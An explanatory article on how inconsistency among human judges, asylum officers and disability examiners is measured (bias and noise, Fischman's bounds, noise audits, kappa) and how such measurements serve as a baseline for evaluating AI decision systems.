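# Measuring inconsistency in human high-stakes judgment as a baseline for evaluating AI decision systems

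## What is adjudicator inconsistency, and why compare AI with it?

Adjudicator inconsistency is variation in case outcomes that comes from who decides the case. An adjudicator is any official who decides individual cases, such as a judge, an asylum officer, a disability examiner or a medical assessor. Scholars have documented this variation since at least 1919, first in criminal courts and later in benefit and immigration systems. AI systems can now read a case file and propose a decision, and anyone judging whether those proposals are consistent enough needs to know how consistent the officials are.

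The differences are easiest to see when many judges sentence the same person. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont to sentence a union official from his case file. He was over 40 and had been convicted at trial of nine counts of extortionate lending and related tax offences. The 45 usable answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Thirteen judges chose fifteen years or more, fifteen chose exactly ten, and eight chose five or fewer. Parole would have narrowed the gap in practice, since the man would have become eligible after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

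Real cases normally go to one adjudicator at a time, so evidence of inconsistency is less direct outside experiments. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *For immigrants seeking asylum in Minnesota, success depends partly on which judge* (2024) describes two relatives from Latin America who shared a lawyer and whose asylum claims had very similar facts. One lost before a judge who granted 11% of asylum claims, and the other won before a judge who granted 30%. The president of the immigration judges' association responded that no two cases are alike, and that evidence and caseloads differ from judge to judge. Comparing two similar cases cannot rule out that explanation the way giving 45 judges the same file can.

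### Who decides, and on what material

In the United States, an asylum officer or an immigration judge decides whether to grant asylum. The applicant has to prove past persecution, or a fear of it, on grounds of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. Much of the evidence can be the applicant's own account. In one Minnesota case, a Somali woman answered detailed questions about a forced marriage and the killing of her brother, and after an hour the judge granted her asylum. Applicants who lose face deportation, and the government provides no lawyer for those who cannot afford one. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that different outcomes are common even among family members fleeing the same danger. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by legal scholars, identified the random assignment of the application to an officer or judge as the most important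 moment in many asylum cases. The passage is reproduced from a Reuters report by TRAC (2017), a research organisation at Syracuse University that tracks immigration court decisions.

A disability examiner and a medical or psychological consultant usually make the first decision on a disability claim together, using medical records, and the consultant usually has no contact with the claimant. According to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Evaluation Under Social Security*, they have to decide whether a medically provable impairment prevents the person from doing any substantial paid work, and whether it will last at least twelve months or end in death. The decision determines whether the claimant receives a monthly income and, often, health insurance. A claimant who is denied can ask a different team to reconsider, and after that can request a hearing before an administrative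 law judge, who may take new evidence and call medical experts. The average time for a hearing decision was 263 days as of December 2025, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. About a quarter of the people who eventually receive disability insurance get it only after a hearing.

A sentencing judge works from what happens in court and from a presentence report, in which the probation office describes the offence and the offender's history. The judge may have wide discretion over the sentence. One of the union official's nine counts alone carried up to twenty years in prison.

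### Bias and noise

Much of the current vocabulary for this variation comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by psychologist Daniel Kahneman, management scholar Olivier Sibony and legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "bias" in the statistical sense, to mean error that points in the same direction on average. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots land all over the target.

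The word "unwanted" matters in the definition because nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, whereas an organisation that is supposed to give consistent judgments has a problem if its members differ. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman also pointed out that an organisation can measure its noise without knowing the correct answer. In a noise audit, it gives the same file to several people who do the same job and looks at the spread of their answers. To measure bias, somebody also has to say what the correct answer is.

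Noise has three components. Level noise is a difference in average severity or generosity between adjudicators, as when one judge gives a year more than another for every kind of crime. Pattern noise is a stable difference in which cases each adjudicator treats severely. Suppose Judge A gives 24 months for a fraud and 60 for a drug sale, while Judge B gives 60 for the fraud and 24 for the drug sale. Both average 42 months, so comparing their averages would miss the difference, even though each defendant's sentence depends heavily on the judge. Occasion noise is variation in how the same adjudicator would decide the same file at different times, such as when rested and when tired.

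The proportions of the three kinds of noise vary by field. Slides from the National Academies list pattern noise as the largest. The 1974 experiment fits that ranking, since Partridge and Eldridge found that almost all judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's summary of the experiment describes some judges as lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, and others as the reverse, but Partridge and Eldridge themselves could discern no pattern that explained the variation. For asylum, *Noise* predicts that level noise will dominate.

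Bias and noise combine in a simple way. Take a judgment that is a number, and suppose that a true value exists. Each judge's error is the distance from the true value to the average judgment, plus the distance from the average judgment to that judge's own. Square the errors and average them. The cross terms cancel, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

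where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the correct sentence in some case is 60 months, and five judges give 51, 63, 69, 75 and 87. Their average is 69, so the bias is 9 months. The deviations from that average are −18, −6, 0, 6 and 18, whose squares average 144, so the noise is 12 months. The errors themselves are −9, 3, 9, 15 and 27, and their squares average 225, which is 81 + 144.

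Suppose an AI system gives 75 months on this file every time. It has no noise, but its bias is 15 months, so its mean squared error is 225, the same as that of the five judges. Its error would fall to 100 if it always gave 70 months and rise to 400 if it always gave 80. Cutting noise reduces total error by the full amount only if the bias stays the same.

The identity applies only to judgments that are numerical and have a true value, and both conditions limit its use in adjudication. The length of a prison sentence is a number, but whether there is one correct length for a given offender is open to dispute. Squaring the errors also assumes that a year too many is as harmful as a year too few, and that one error of 24 months is as harmful as four errors of 12 months.

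Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant or refuse a claim, need their own measures because splitting their error into bias and noise is not informative. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and 70% of adjudicators would grant a claim that the law requires them to grant, the squared bias is 0.09 and the squared noise is 0.21. The total, 0.30, is the share of adjudicators who would get the case wrong, and both parts can be calculated from that share alone.

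### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) defines inconsistency as the probability that two randomly chosen adjudicators would decide the same randomly chosen case differently. If seven of ten asylum officers would grant a particular claim and three would refuse it, then 21 of the 45 possible pairs of officers disagree, and the inconsistency on that claim is 47%. The system's inconsistency is the average over all claims. Court records normally show only one adjudicator's decision per case, so researchers can usually only set bounds on this average.

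Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require one particular result. An error is a decision that conflicts with the result the law does require. Measuring either requires a theory of what the law demands, and legal philosophers disagree about that. Ronald Dworkin argued that every case has a right answer, which would make indeterminacy zero. Sceptics who equate law with whatever courts decide cannot call any decision an error. Researchers can measure inconsistency without settling this dispute, which is a large part of its appeal to them.

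The theory matters again when interpreting the disagreement. When two officers differ on a case, one of them is wrong if the law requires a grant, but neither is wrong if the law leaves the matter open. A high rate of inconsistency might therefore reflect many errors, or a legal standard so loose that few decisions could be wrong.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case incorrectly and in exactly the same way. Their inconsistency is zero and their error rate is 100%. If a third judge joins who decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs disagree in every case, so inconsistency rises to 67%. But the error rate falls to 67% if the three share the work equally.

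Fischman separates errors of result from errors of justification and notes that every decision in a system could have a faulty justification while some still reached the right result. Counting grants and refusals would miss the faulty reasoning, as would scoring only an AI system's final answers.

Inconsistency is still worth measuring because it shows how far people can predict what will happen to them and whether similar cases are treated similarly. How much consistency is worth when the decisions may be wrong is a separate question.

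### The baseline, and three claims about AI

A baseline is the measured performance of the existing arrangement, against which a proposed replacement is compared. Without one, a result about an AI system is hard to interpret. Suppose a system changes its answer on one disability file in ten when run twice. That may be alarming, but it would look different if human examiners changed theirs on one file in five. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that public officials should ask whether a digital system would demonstrably improve on the status quo, rather than whether it would be perfect.

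AI and human inconsistency must be compared using the same kind of variation. Variation between repeated runs of one AI system corresponds to occasion noise, the variation within a single adjudicator. Comparing it with disagreement between adjudicators would make the AI look better than it should. Differences between AI models are the closer counterpart of differences between people. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared language models' ratings of words, for example on how strongly a word relates to hearing or smell. The models differed in their general tendencies and in how they rated particular words, much as judges differ in level and in pattern. Rating words is very different from deciding asylum claims, so the sizes of those differences do not carry over.

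People who recommend AI for adjudication may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one does not establish the others.

The most modest claim for AI is that it varies less than people do. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers by running the AI repeatedly on the same files, changing the model version and prompt where an agency might, and conducting a noise audit of the officials who now decide such files.

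A stronger claim is that AI makes fewer errors. Testing it requires a reference standard, meaning a decision to treat as correct in each case, which is hard to find in law. The two claims are often made together. *Governing by Algorithm* (Sunstein, 2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise and that, to the extent that they do, they prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. This holds for a fixed formula applied to numerical judgments as long as bias does not grow, and Sunstein accepts that algorithms can encode or perpetuate discrimination. The premise that algorithms eliminate noise needs checking for language models, because many of them can give different answers to the same input. Removing that variation may also have a drawback. In *Machine individuality*, settings that made a model's output repeatable matched human ratings less closely than averaging over varied outputs did, for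 every model and every type of rating, though the difference in correlation was small, at about 0.03.

The third claim is that AI would improve the whole process, including delays, appeals, the work of staff and how they use the output. A tool can be accurate on test files and still make a benefits system worse, for example if staff stop reading the records behind its summaries. The use of AI on American veterans' benefits claims shows why the whole process needs to be tested separately. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that Department of Veterans Affairs officials said AI would not replace the people who process claims, and that a member of Congress passed on complaints from some employees that the technology was producing incorrect information. Four months later, Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’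 claims soar*, reported employees' accounts of an automated tool that was meant to speed up the review of claims but made mistakes that could delay or deny benefits. Those accounts are a reason to investigate, but establishing that the tool made matters worse would require comparing error rates and waiting times for similar claims with and without it, counting both the mistakes staff caught before a decision went out and the ones they missed.

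## How is inconsistency measured when each case is decided only once?

Most cases go to only one adjudicator, so researchers who estimate inconsistency from case records usually start with decision rates, the share of cases each adjudicator decides one way. Two adjudicators' decision rates set a minimum and a maximum for how often the two would disagree, but these can be far apart. Narrowing the range requires further evidence, such as a second decision on some of the same cases.

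### What random assignment makes possible

Suppose Judge A grants 20% of asylum claims and Judge B grants 35%. The difference could come from the judges or from the claims. Random assignment removes the second explanation because it makes each judge's cases a fair sample of the whole pool. Given enough cases, 20% is then a good estimate of the share A would have granted if A had decided every claim.

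Comparing judges' decisions measures inconsistency only if their cases come from the same pool. American immigration courts generally assign cases at random only within one court and one period, so a gap between a judge in New York and a judge in Minnesota can reflect differences between their claims. Fischman also notes that a court may send all claims by unaccompanied children to one judge.

What happens after cases are assigned can also bias the comparison between judges. In New York, asylum seekers were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. Many studies drop these claims, which removes more unsuccessful cases from strict judges' records than from lenient judges' and makes the strict judges look more lenient than they are. Fischman instead counted these claims as refusals.

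Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, the gap between two judges' decision rates can be much smaller than the rate at which they would disagree about the same cases. The gap measures only how many more people would win before one judge than before the other. Two judges who each decide for the plaintiff half the time have a gap of zero. They would never disagree if they favoured the same half of the plaintiffs, would disagree in every case if they favoured opposite halves, and would disagree in half the cases if they both flipped coins.

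### Fischman's bounds

Let p be the share of cases that Judge A would grant, q the share that Judge B would grant, and a the share that both would grant. A alone would grant p − a and B alone would grant q − a, so

disagreement = p + q − 2a

Random assignment lets researchers estimate p and q. They cannot observe a because no case went to both judges, but they can work out its largest and smallest possible values.

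The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. If it is that large, the stricter judge grants nothing that the other would refuse, and disagreement falls to its minimum, |p − q|. At the other extreme the two judges have as few grants in common as possible. If p and q add up to no more than 1, they may have none in common, and they disagree in p + q of the cases. If p and q add up to more than 1, at least p + q − 1 of the cases must overlap, and disagreement can reach only 2 − p − q. Putting these together gives

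|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

If judge A grants 20% of claims and judge B grants 35%, they would disagree in at least 15% of cases, if B would grant every claim that A grants, and in at most 55%, if B would refuse every one of them.

Fischman tested the bounds on two US Supreme Court justices, whose actual rate of disagreement is known because they voted on the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone show only that the two justices disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

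Inconsistency for a whole court is the average over all pairs of judges. Fischman's example is a court of seven judges who would grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. Across the 21 possible pairs, the average gap between grant rates is 21 percentage points, so average inconsistency is at least 21%.

The maximum average disagreement is harder to calculate, because the judges cannot all disagree with one another on every claim. If one judge grants half the claims and a second grants the other half, a third must agree with one of them on each claim. Average disagreement is highest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible over the claims. The seven judges' grant rates add up to 230%, so an average of 2.3 judges would grant each claim. In the most even spread, 70% of the claims are each granted by two judges and 30% by three. With two judges granting a claim and five denying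 it, 10 of the 21 pairs of judges disagree, and with three granting and four denying, 12 do. The average is 10.6 of 21 pairs, or 50.5%.

An interval from 21% to 50.5% is too wide for many practical purposes. If the court retrains its judges to make them more consistent, the intervals before and after the training will probably overlap, and then the court cannot tell from the decision rates whether inconsistency rose or fell.

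Dividing the cases by type can narrow the bounds on how often two judges disagree. For example, half of a court's claims might come from one country and half from another. Judge A grants 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and Judge B does the reverse. Both grant 50% overall, so the lower bound from their overall rates is zero. Within each group, their rates differ by 60 points, so they must disagree on at least 60% of the claims. Averaging the bounds from each group never makes them wider, but it may leave them unchanged.

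### Errors and open questions

Decision rates also imply a minimum number of errors for a court, given an assumption about how often the law leaves the result open. Suppose the law requires a grant in a share g of the cases and leaves a further share d open. A judge who never errs grants between g and g + d of the cases. A judge who grants less than g has wrongly refused at least the shortfall, and a judge who grants more than g + d has wrongly granted at least the excess. Because g is unknown, Fischman tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the fewest errors on average. Repeating this for every value of d produces what Fischman calls an indeterminacy-error curve. Combinations of error and indeterminacy below the curve are impossible given the judges' rates.

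If every case in the seven-judge court has one right answer, d is zero. Errors are then fewest if the law requires a grant in exactly 30% of cases, the middle judge's rate. The seven judges' rates differ from 30% by 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 percentage points, an average of 12.9, so at least 12.9% of decisions must be wrong if the judges have equal caseloads. If instead no judge ever errs, the law must leave at least half of all cases open, because the open cases have to account for the whole gap between the strictest judge's 10% and the most lenient judge's 60%. If 20% of cases are open, the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 5.7%.

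These are minimums, and the true error rate may be far higher. If all seven judges granted exactly 30% of claims, the curve would be consistent with zero errors, even though the judges could be granting the wrong 30%.

What a court should do about disagreement depends partly on whether it comes from judges' errors or from law that doesn't settle the case. *Refugee Roulette* recommended better screening and training of immigration judges and closer review on appeal, which should help if the judges are making mistakes. The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky expected only marginal improvements from such measures, partly because in his view the law leaves many asylum cases open. If he is right about that, it is less clear why an appeal court should exercise the discretion rather than the immigration judge.

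### Asylum cases in New York

Fischman applied these methods to the New York Immigration Court in 2003, when it was the busiest of 53 such courts. To make the judges' caseloads comparable, Fischman used only claims by Chinese applicants and left out people who had raised asylum as a defence against deportation. Many of those people were in detention, and the court may not have assigned their cases at random. An asylum officer had already declined to grant each of the remaining 2,593 claims, so the results describe claims that reach a judge, not asylum claims in general.

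Twenty-seven judges each decided at least 50 of these claims. Their grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. Average inconsistency, the share of claims on which two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed, was therefore between 28.8% and 51.7%.

If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law allowed either outcome in 20% of claims, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The judges could have avoided error only if the law allowed either outcome in at least 84% of claims, and few lawyers would agree that asylum law does.

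These figures come from a conference draft of the 2014 article. In a note to the participants, Fischman warned of a problem with the draft's use of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, but he suspected that fixing it would change little. He calculated the 28.8% and 51.7% as if each judge's observed rate were exact, so the problem mainly affects the 99% confidence interval of 26.6% to 51.7%. That interval is provisional, but sampling error would have to be many times larger to create as much uncertainty as the gap between floor and ceiling.

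The width of the bounds limits their use as a baseline for AI. If two AI models disagreed on 40% of these same claims, the court's records could not show whether they were more or less consistent with each other than a typical pair of New York judges. The comparison would be clear only if the models' disagreement rate fell outside the bounds, such as 15% (lower than the judges' rate) or 60% (higher).

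### Why small caseloads exaggerate the gaps

A judge's observed grant rate depends partly on which cases the judge happens to be assigned. Ten judges with identical standards will therefore have different rates, and a researcher who attributes those differences to the judges will find inconsistency where there is none. The following figures assume that every judge would grant exactly 30% of cases if they decided the whole pool.

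| Cases per judge | Average gap between two judges | Gap between highest and lowest of ten judges |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 3 points | 7 points |

If ten judges decided 25 cases each, chance alone would typically make the most generous judge's grant rate appear 28 percentage points higher than the strictest judge's. Chance cannot explain the New York results in this way, because the judges there had about 90 cases each, and at that number it would rarely move a judge's rate by more than 10 points in either direction.

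The simplest precaution is to leave out judges with few cases, but that discards data and does not remove all the distortion. Fischman corrects the floor with the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new set of cases at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the floor each time. Each redraw adds chance variation to that already in the data, so the average recalculated floor exceeds the original floor by roughly as much as the original exceeds the true floor. The researcher subtracts this difference from the original. Fischman cautions that the correction may still be too small when caseloads are small and the judges' true rates are nearly equal.

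Another method splits the cases in two. Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, used half of a Brazilian court's cases to identify the stricter judge in each pair and the other half to measure the gap between them. A judge who looked strict by chance in the first half is no more likely to look strict by chance in the second, so the chance part of the gap averages out. This method can slightly underestimate the gap, because the first half will sometimes put two similar judges in the wrong order.

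Shrinkage is useful when the aim is to estimate a particular judge's rate. It pulls each observed rate towards the court's average, and pulls hardest on judges with few cases:

estimate = court average + w × (observed rate − court average)

The weight w is the variance of the judges' true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose the court's average is 30%, the judges' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one judge has granted 13 of 25 claims, or 52%. The variance due to luck is about 0.3 × 0.7 / 25 = 0.0084 and the variance of true rates is 0.01, so w is 0.54 and the estimate is 42%. If the judge had granted 52% of 400 claims, w would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 51%.

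However, the estimated variance of the true rates is a better basis for measuring a whole court's inconsistency than shrunken rates are. Shrunken rates lie closer together than the true rates do, so a floor calculated from them will be too low.

### Do judges rank cases alike?

Researchers call judges monotonic if they all rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. If one judge is stricter than another overall, that judge is then at least as strict in every case. Disagreement between monotonic judges equals the gap between their rates, so Fischman's floor would be the exact amount of disagreement.

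Two monotonic judges with the same rate must therefore decide every case identically, as *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out. Monotonic judges have level noise but no pattern noise or occasion noise. A judge who is harsh with drug dealers and gentle with fraudsters breaks the common ranking (pattern noise), and so does a judge who would decide the same file differently on another day (occasion noise). Records with one decision per case cannot separate these two kinds of noise.

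Fischman regards perfect monotonicity as implausible, but expects judges to come closer to it when the cases all concern one area of law. Much economic research still depends on the assumption. To study the effects of prison, for example, economists compare defendants who happened to get a strict judge with those who happened to get a lenient one. The standard interpretation of the result requires that the strict judge would have imprisoned everyone the lenient judge did.

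Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests of whether judges rank defendants alike. One approach is to divide the cases by type. A judge who is stricter than another overall should also be stricter in drug cases and in violence cases considered separately. Another approach is to compare defendants' later outcomes. If two judges detain the same share of defendants and rank them alike, they detain the same kinds of people, so their defendants should have the same later outcomes on average. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) develops a test of this kind and applies it to pretrial detention in New York. Failing this test could mean that the judges rank defendants differently, or that they affect later outcomes in some way other than through detention.

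### A second decision-maker

Some institutions do produce two decisions on the same case. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used this to study the Federal Court of Canada, which reviews refusals of refugee status. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If the first judge finds that there is one, a second judge holds a full hearing. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages.

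The second judges' decisions can show differences between the first judges that don't appear in the first judges' rates. Suppose Judges A and B each let 20 of every 100 claimants through to a hearing, so the floor calculated from their rates is zero. The second judges then allow 12 of A's 20 claimants but only 6 of B's. If A and B had picked the same people, the second judges should have allowed about the same number from each.

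Fischman's floor turns this into a minimum rate of disagreement. Among the claimants whom a second judge would allow, A let through 12 and B let through 6, so A and B differ on at least 6. Among those whom a second judge would refuse, A let through 8 and B let through 14, so they differ on at least 6 more. A and B must therefore disagree about at least 12 of every 100 claimants, even though they let claimants through at the same overall rate. The argument requires the second judges to decide each claim on its merits, without regard to who let it through.

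The 2017 version of the study went beyond bounds by fitting a statistical model in which each judge has a threshold and sees the strength of a claim with some error. Under that model, judges with the same approval rate disagreed about 13.2% of claimants, and a similarly severe colleague would have rejected 57.6% of the claimants an average judge approved. *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Norris, 2018) describes this as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins. A summary from Norris (2018) instead gives a bound that does not depend on the model, which is 10% for pairs of judges with similar severity.

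A later version of the study estimates that judges disagree on at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate of about 7% from existing methods. The average approval rate was only 14%, but disagreement can exceed that rate because judges may approve different claimants. Two judges who each approve 14% of claimants would disagree on about 28% of cases if they never approved the same ones, and on about 24% if they chose at random. A minimum of 17% is therefore high for a court that refuses most claimants. The same analysis rejects monotonicity for these judges.

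The 2017 paper also offers some evidence about the sources of disagreement. Judges became much more consistent with experience, with the largest improvement in their first year. Judges in their first five years were less consistent when their workload was high, but more experienced judges were not. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which gave a committee of legal experts a veto over candidates, were more consistent than earlier appointees. Norris thought the disagreement came more from mistakes in assessing individual claims than from differences in ideology or in interpreting the statute, but called the evidence only suggestive.

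According to the model, 19.4% of the refusals under review would have been overturned if every claimant had reached the second stage, a full hearing, compared with the 6% that were. The difference is about 7,700 families between 1995 and 2012 who would have won at a full hearing but never got one. This estimate depends more on the model than the bounds do, because it requires predicting how second judges would have treated claimants they never saw.

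Consistency in this study means agreement with colleagues about which claims are strong, so a judge who understood refugee law better than the rest of the court could score badly. A survey of refugee lawyers provides some reassurance, because their opinions of the judges were in line with the estimates, although lawyers may share the court's habits of thought.

### Judges who sit together

Appeal courts allow a more direct test of monotonicity, because several judges vote on the same case. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) summarises Sigstad's study of over 2,900 such cases from Norway, Brazil and the United States. In up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, a usually more lenient judge voted for the harsher outcome while a usually stricter colleague voted against it.

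One pair of judges in São Paulo shows how this affects the bounds. Judges Castro and Coelho decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in eight, Castro in two, and they agreed in the rest. The gap between their rates is six cases out of 59, or 10%, but they disagreed in ten, or 17%. Each case in which Castro was stricter adds to the disagreement but reduces the gap.

Sigstad found at least one reversal of this kind in 35% of the São Paulo cases, 49% of cases from a Brazilian superior court and 42% of US Supreme Court cases. The figures are high partly because large panels contain many pairs of judges. A São Paulo panel of five has ten pairs, and in cases with a reversal, about two of the ten showed one. In such cases on the nine-member Supreme Court, about three of the 36 pairs did. The São Paulo cases are also unusually contentious, since a fourth and fifth judge vote there only after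 one of the first three has dissented from a ruling against the defendant.

A weaker condition held much more often. Sigstad tested whether the judges who took the tougher side in a case were stricter on average than those who did not. This condition failed in only 11%, 9% and 4% of cases in the three courts. These low failure rates keep the distortion small when economists use random assignment to estimate the effects of prison. They are less reassuring about consistency, because a defendant is just as exposed to the luck of the draw when the usually more lenient judge would be the tougher one.

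The indirect tests did not detect these reversals. Sigstad removed the information about which votes belonged to the same case, so that the data looked like single-judge records, and then ran the standard tests. Judges who were strict in drug cases were also strict in property cases, and the results gave no firm grounds for rejecting monotonicity in either São Paulo or the Supreme Court. An agency whose adjudicators pass such a test has therefore learned little about whether they rank cases alike.

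Panels have a drawback too, because judges influence one another. The votes that São Paulo judges cast when voting first, on different cases, imply that two of them would disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs who sat together disagreed in only 0.6%. When the first judge to vote was 10 points stricter, the second judge's rate of voting for the prosecution rose by 7.6 points, whereas a stricter second judge hardly affected the first. Swiss asylum appeals show a similar pattern. *Inferring individual preferences from group decisions* estimates individual judges' views from the unanimous rulings of three-judge panels, and concludes that the presiding judge's view alone determined the result in 45% of cases. Counting dissents on such a court would greatly understate how differently its members would decide alone.

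Sigstad compared the votes of the fourth and fifth judges in São Paulo, who vote after a colleague has dissented, and found little sign that the fifth followed the fourth. In 12% of their disagreements, the judge who was usually more lenient cast the stricter vote.

That percentage provides a rough way of getting from a gap to a rate of disagreement. If v is the share of disagreements that run against the judges' usual order, then

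gap = disagreement × (1 − 2v)

No single multiplier can convert the gap between judges' rates into a disagreement rate for both courts. With v at 12%, disagreement is about 1.3 times the gap, which would turn New York's floor of 28.8% into an estimate of 38%. If the older estimate of 7% is the average gap in rates, the Canadian results imply that v is at least 30% and disagreement is at least 2.5 times the gap. Multiplying the New York floor by 2.5 gives 72%, which is impossible because the ceiling is 51.7%. The New York judges' rates were so far apart that differences in severity must account for much of their disagreement, while in Canada most of it came from judges choosing different people.

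## What can be learned by giving several people the same file?

Giving several adjudicators the same file shows directly how often they disagree, which decision rates cannot show. If the same people decide some of the files again later, researchers can also tell stable differences between adjudicators from variation within each one. The main drawback is that the exercise is less realistic than actual casework, because nobody's sentence or claim depends on the answers.

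### How to run a noise audit

A noise audit begins with choosing the files. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the procedure from the book *Noise*, in which experts in the type of judgment under study prepare cases that resemble the organisation's real work. Partridge and Eldridge started from real cases. They picked twenty categories of federal crime, most of them common, and asked chief probation officers for presentence reports that would not strike a judge as unusual. They then changed names, places and dates. The judges on the organising committee did not help approve the cases, because they would later give sentences in them.

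The choice of files limits what an audit can establish. Rarer offences were underrepresented in the 1974 set, so Partridge and Eldridge warned against using it to estimate how often the region's judges would disagree about whether to send a defendant to prison. An agency that wants such an estimate should draw files at random from its caseload.

Next, each adjudicator decides the files alone, using identical material. In 1974, fifty judges received five reports a week for six weeks. Partridge and Eldridge did not send a report to any judge who had sentenced the real defendant, since that judge would know things the others did not. For ten further files, they prepared two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty, and gave each version to a random half of the judges. They did this to test whether particular facts caused disagreement.

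The organisers also need a rule for unusable answers. Some judges in 1974 asked for more information instead of passing sentence, and others gave ambiguous or unlawful sentences. Partridge and Eldridge left all of these answers out of their rankings. This may hide some disagreement, because a judge who wants more information has reacted differently from one who is ready to decide.

The last step before the analysis is to repeat some of the files, ideally months later, with the names changed and new files mixed in. Adjudicators may remember their first answer if the repeat comes too soon, and the law or their general views may have changed if it comes too late. Partridge and Eldridge did not repeat any files, because they were studying differences between judges. Repeats are more familiar in medicine. Collins's textbook chapter *Noise* cites pathologists whose ratings of the same biopsies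 on two occasions had a correlation of only 0.63.

### Separating level, pattern and occasion noise

The results form a table of files by adjudicators by repetitions. Suppose two judges sentence the same two offenders twice, some months apart, and give these sentences in months:

| File | Judge A, first time | Judge A, second time | Judge B, first time | Judge B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
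| Fraud | 41 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| Drug sale | 47 | 43 | 73 | 77 |

Judge A's four sentences average 44 months and Judge B's average 56. The level noise is 6 months, because each judge's average is that far from the overall average of 50.

The average sentence is 40 months for the fraud and 60 for the drug sale. If the judges differed only in level, A would give 34 and 54 months, and B would give 46 and 66. In fact A averages 43 and 45, and B averages 37 and 75. Each of these is 9 months away from what the judge's general severity would predict, which is the pattern noise. Finally, each sentence is 2 months away from the same judge's average for that file, which is the occasion noise. The squares add up:

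total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

121 = 36 + 81 + 4

Total noise, the standard deviation of the sentences around the average for their file, is therefore 11 months. Some accounts have only two terms on the right side of the equation. For example, *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the framework to cancer treatment, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

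An average of two sentences still contains some occasion noise, so a careful analyst would adjust these figures. For these two judges and two files, the adjustment raises squared occasion noise from 4 to 8 and lowers each of the other two terms by 1.

Without the repeats, nobody could separate pattern noise from occasion noise. In the first round alone, the judges' averages are still 44 and 56, but each sentence is 7 months away from what the judge's severity would predict. In the second round alone, the distance is 11 months. Each figure combines the judge's stable reaction to the file with the effect of that particular day. The standard statistical model for one rating per person per file, set out in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, has one term for files, one for raters and a single residual for everything else.

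Repeats also help with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two officials disagree with each other on 30% of files, and each reverses their own decision on 12% when they see the files again. If both officials were equally likely to say yes to any given file, the two percentages would be equal. The 18-point difference therefore comes from stable differences between the officials, whether in level or in pattern. The same design works for AI, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used it to separate disagreement between AI models scoring answers from variation in one model's repeated scores.

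### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of files on which two adjudicators reach the same result. It is easy to understand, and subtracting it from 1 gives their inconsistency. But when one result is rare, raw agreement can make adjudicators look more consistent than they are. Two officers who each grant 5% of claims at random will agree on about 90% of them, almost always because both refuse.

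Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the officers grant shares p and q of the claims, then

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same raw agreement can produce very different values, as with these two sets of 100 claims:

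| | Each officer grants 50% | Each officer grants 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 45 | 0 |
| Only one grants | 10 | 10 |
| Both refuse | 45 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the first set, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second, it is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Real data show the same effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on automatically extracting reasoning from court judgments, scores for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reworks data from 60 eye examinations, in which two examiners agreed on 53. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes", and 0.77 after they were rebalanced to 27 "yes" and 26 "no".

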